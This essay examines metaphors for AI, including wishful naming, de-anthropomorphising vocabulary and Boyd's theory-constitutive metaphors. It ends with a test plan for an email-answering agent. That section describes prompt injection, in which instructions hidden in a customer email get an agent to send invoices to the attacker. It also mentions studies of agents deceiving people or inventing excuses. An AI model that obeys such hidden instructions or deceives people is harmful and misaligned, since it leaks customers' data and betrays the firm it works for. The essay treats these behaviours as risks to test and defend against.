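Taking the metaphor as fact affected what researchers tried to build. If thinking is manipulating symbols, a thinking program needs symbols for everything it may have to think about, and it must search through them. This worked for small, closed problems but not for larger ones. A program with ten options at each of 12 steps has a trillion sequences to consider. At a million sequences a second, that takes more than 11 days, and a thirteenth step would increase it to nearly four months. Researchers responded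 with faster machines and better ways of organising facts. West and Travis suspected that the difficulty came from the metaphor rather than the aim of imitating a mind.

Later events only partly support West and Travis. One of the alternatives they listed was connectionism, which uses networks of simple units and led to today's language models. Nobody has to enter facts into these models by hand. But West and Travis thought it a drawback that connectionist systems would still contain a copy of the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation changed the model's behaviour. So the mistake may have been writing the copy by hand, rather than having one at all. A better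 metaphor might not have saved much time, since neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1991.

The comparison may be changing direction again. *LLMorphism* (2026) defines its title as the biased belief that human minds work like language models. Engineers borrowed words such as "learning" from psychology, and some people now infer from a chatbot's fluency that their own thinking is only prediction.

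### Speaking literally

A simpler remedy would be to stop using metaphors. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND, and so assumed what they still had to prove. He called these names wishful mnemonics. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes his advice to call such a part "G0034" instead, and then to try to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

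*Danger of Suggestive Terminology* quotes McDermott calling descriptive names in ordinary programming "liberating and enlightening". AI programs were presumably different because anyone can check whether a routine called SORT has sorted a list, but there was no agreed way to check whether one called UNDERSTAND had understood its input.

Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends Drew McDermott's complaint about wishful names in AI programs to the names of tests. Researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When a program did well on one of these tests, a news outlet ran a headline saying that computers were "getting better than humans at reading".

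Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and their co-author Zukerman made a more detailed proposal in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026). As Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Inie et al.*, they sort human-like wording into eight categories and suggest replacements. Some of these work better than others:

| Usual wording | Suggested wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Makes clear who acted |
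| Image recognition | Image labelling | Describes the output instead of a mental act |
| The model shows bias | The model reflects bias | Replaces a person with a mirror |
| The model consumes data | Data is used in setting model weights | Removes the eating, but doesn't mention the developer |
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation | Sounds more modest, but could also describe a slot machine |

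The most useful changes in wording make it clear who is responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* similarly argues that saying a system "decided" something draws attention away from the company that configured, tested and deployed it. But Hou and colleagues found little sign that such rewording affects readers, so the main benefit may be to writers, who have to work out who did what. McDermott also thought that a wishful name misled the researcher who chose it more than anyone else.

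Technical language also contains metaphors. *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) lists AI terms that came from psychology and brain science, including "neuron", "memory" and "attention". In a language model, attention is a calculation. For each token, the model scores the tokens so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to blend information from the tokens. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Nothing in this description implies that a model can get distracted as a tired driver can, although the word "attention" might suggest it.

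A manager can learn from a mechanical description which accounts an agent has access to, or that correcting the agent doesn't change the model's parameters. Such a description is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do next. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, applies Dennett's defence of mental terms to this problem. Someone who works out an agent's apparent goal from the first half of a run can predict the second half far better than someone who doesn't attribute a goal to it. The paper doesn't claim that the agent has the mental states these terms would describe in a person.

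Researchers can also set strict conditions for using a word that usually describes people, such as "deceive". According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives someone only if it gives them false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. An agent that is mistaken doesn't meet this condition, however misleading its answer.

Bender and Inie concede that technical descriptions mean little to the average user, and they ask writers to create "empowering metaphors". So they disagree with their opponents mainly about which metaphors to use. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, also accepts metaphors, despite the title of his 2023 essay, *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*. He objects to saying that AI is like X. He would rather say that one aspect of AI is like X, or that one type of AI system is like X when people use it in a particular way,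 which makes the metaphor's purpose part of the sentence.

Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform the vocabulary of AI, but they hope its misleading associations will fade. Their example is "horsepower", which James Watt defined by measuring the work of horses so that he could sell steam engines. Nobody now takes the word to mean that engines are like horses. The associations of "understanding" will probably last longer, because it lacks an exact definition like horsepower's 550 foot-pounds per second, and because chatbots sound like people, whereas engines don't look like horses.

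### Metaphors that become theory

The philosopher Richard Boyd raised a harder problem in 1979. He accepted that some scientific metaphors are only teaching aids, since physicists can describe an atom without mentioning the solar system. But he argued that others are part of the theory itself, because scientists have no other way yet to express their claims. His main examples came from psychologists who described thought as a kind of information processing. Such a metaphor lets researchers refer to something they don't yet understand and gives them reason to find out how far the comparison holds, which is close to exploring what Hesse called the neutral analogy.

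The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn went further, in a passage that West and Travis quote. He wanted researchers to treat computation as a literal description of thought, because a metaphor gives them too much freedom. They can say that the mind is like a computer without saying what the similarities are, whereas the claim that thinking is computation rules some things out. For instance, if one mental task takes more computational steps than another, and the steps happen one after the other at a steady speed, the task with more steps should take longer.

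Pylyshyn is right that a theory should rule things out, but a literal theory can be provisional too. Holding a metaphor provisionally means being willing to drop it, though some metaphors may never need to be dropped. It matters whether people came to take a metaphor literally because of evidence or because of repetition. Physicists speak of the "colour" of quarks, the particles that make up protons, without thinking that quarks have a visible colour. They rely only on a likeness between the ways that colours and quarks combine.

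In a 1985 textbook, McDermott and Eugene Charniak called the idea that the brain performs a kind of computation the "fundamental working assumption, or central dogma of AI". The phrase shows how easily the two attitudes can be confused, since researchers expect to revise a working assumption if necessary, but not a dogma.

Boyd's argument does show that dropping a metaphor at its first failure would be hasty. Maxwell's theory gave the wrong ratio of specific heats for common gases, but physicists would have been foolish to give up on molecules. When a prediction fails, it makes sense to look first for the part of the comparison that produced it, and to drop only that part if the metaphor's purpose doesn't depend on it. But each repair should lead to a new prediction. Otherwise people can keep repairing a metaphor forever, as they can with a mirror whose curve may take any shape.

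### Using several metaphors

Someone with six metaphors can always choose the one that fits what has just happened. They can call a chatbot a mirror when it flatters a user and an oracle when it gives a confident wrong answer. Metaphors used this way appear to explain everything without committing the person using them to any claim.

West and Travis see no problem with using several metaphors for one subject, and judge each by how fruitful it is in suggesting lines of research. This isn't strict enough, because a bad metaphor can also suggest a lot of research. A better rule is to rely on a metaphor only after someone has used it to make a prediction that could turn out false. The shoggoth does badly by this rule. Barak jokes that it is a perfect metaphor for AI because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, so people can agree on it whatever they think about AI.

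The parrot metaphor does better because it leads to predictions that can fail. Barak compares two versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020. The average training penalty was 1.97 for the version with 13 billion parameters and 1.73 for the one with 175 billion, which means the probability of guessing the next token rose from roughly 14 to 17.7 per cent. If these models only repeated patterns of words, the larger one should have been only slightly better. Instead, accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers rose from 9.2 to 94.2 per cent. The scoring exaggerates this jump, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but the jump is still hard to explain as parroting.

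A metaphor can fail for one purpose and remain useful for another. Barak thinks human learning is a good metaphor for how neural networks learn. It implies that models, like schoolchildren, should benefit greatly from starting with easy material. In 2023 he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of this, and he kept the metaphor without that inference.

A prediction requires a specific question, and the three coordinates that Qadri and colleagues proposed can help people choose one. But more metaphors require more tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If six independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. People should therefore repeat a test that gives a surprising result before acting on it.

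### An agent that answers email

Imagine a firm whose AI agent reads 400 customer emails a day and drafts replies, which staff check and send. The manager is considering whether to let the agent send them itself. Each metaphor suggests something to worry about and a test that the firm could run on a copy of its email system:

| Metaphor | Risk it points to | Risk it misses | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
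| Mirror | The agent gives way to whoever is writing and promises refunds the firm doesn't owe | It sends a private file to the wrong person | Send calm, angry and flattering versions of the same complaint and compare what the replies promise |
| Library | It states a policy that isn't in any of the firm's documents | It quotes a real document that the customer shouldn't see | Try to trace every factual claim in 200 drafts to a document |
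| Oracle | People believe a confident mistake | It does harm that doesn't depend on anyone believing it, such as leaking an address | Put known errors into drafts and count how many the staff catch |
| Weather system | Similar emails get different answers | An attacker searches for wording that makes it misbehave | Run 100 old emails 20 times each with small changes in wording, and count the replies that differ in substance |
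| Ecosystem | Two firms' agents keep answering each other, or one flaw affects every customer | It sends one damaging reply to one customer | Let it correspond with a copy of itself and see whether the exchange stops |
| Assistant | It misunderstands its instructions or exceeds them | It obeys a stranger | Hide instructions in 100 test emails and count how many it follows |

Any of these tests could count against the metaphor that suggested it. If the calm and angry complaints get the same refund, for example, the firm has less reason to think of the agent as a mirror when considering refunds. The oracle test might also show that staff miss most of the errors. Their checking would then provide less protection than the manager thought, and the firm would lose less by giving it up.

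The hidden instructions are probably the most important test. The firm's instructions and the customer's email both enter the model's context window as text, so the model may follow a request in the email for last month's invoices as if it came from the firm. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A human assistant would normally know who their employer is. Staff who check replies may notice an attached invoice, but if the agent sends its own replies, nobody will see the invoice before it goes out. Allowing the agent to reply only to the original sender wouldn't help, because the sender is the attacker.

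The assistant metaphor also helps us see the kind of conflict that *Trilemma* studies. Suppose a customer asks why an order is late, and the reason is a supplier's financial trouble, which the firm has promised to keep secret. The agent can reveal the secret, invent an excuse or leave the question unanswered. The firm should decide which of these it wants before testing what the agent does.

Even if the agent ignored all 100 hidden instructions, its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. If one email in a thousand contains a real attack, the firm will receive about 100 attacks in 250 working days, and at that rate the agent might obey three of them. The number could be higher, since attackers will reuse any wording that works.

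The firm could write eight standard replies, such as a confirmation that an order has arrived, and use ordinary software to ensure that the agent can send only those. Staff would continue to check the rest. This is much like Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle with a few prepared answers. An attacker might still trick the agent into sending the wrong standard reply, but the agent couldn't attach an invoice. The firm would need to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updated the model.
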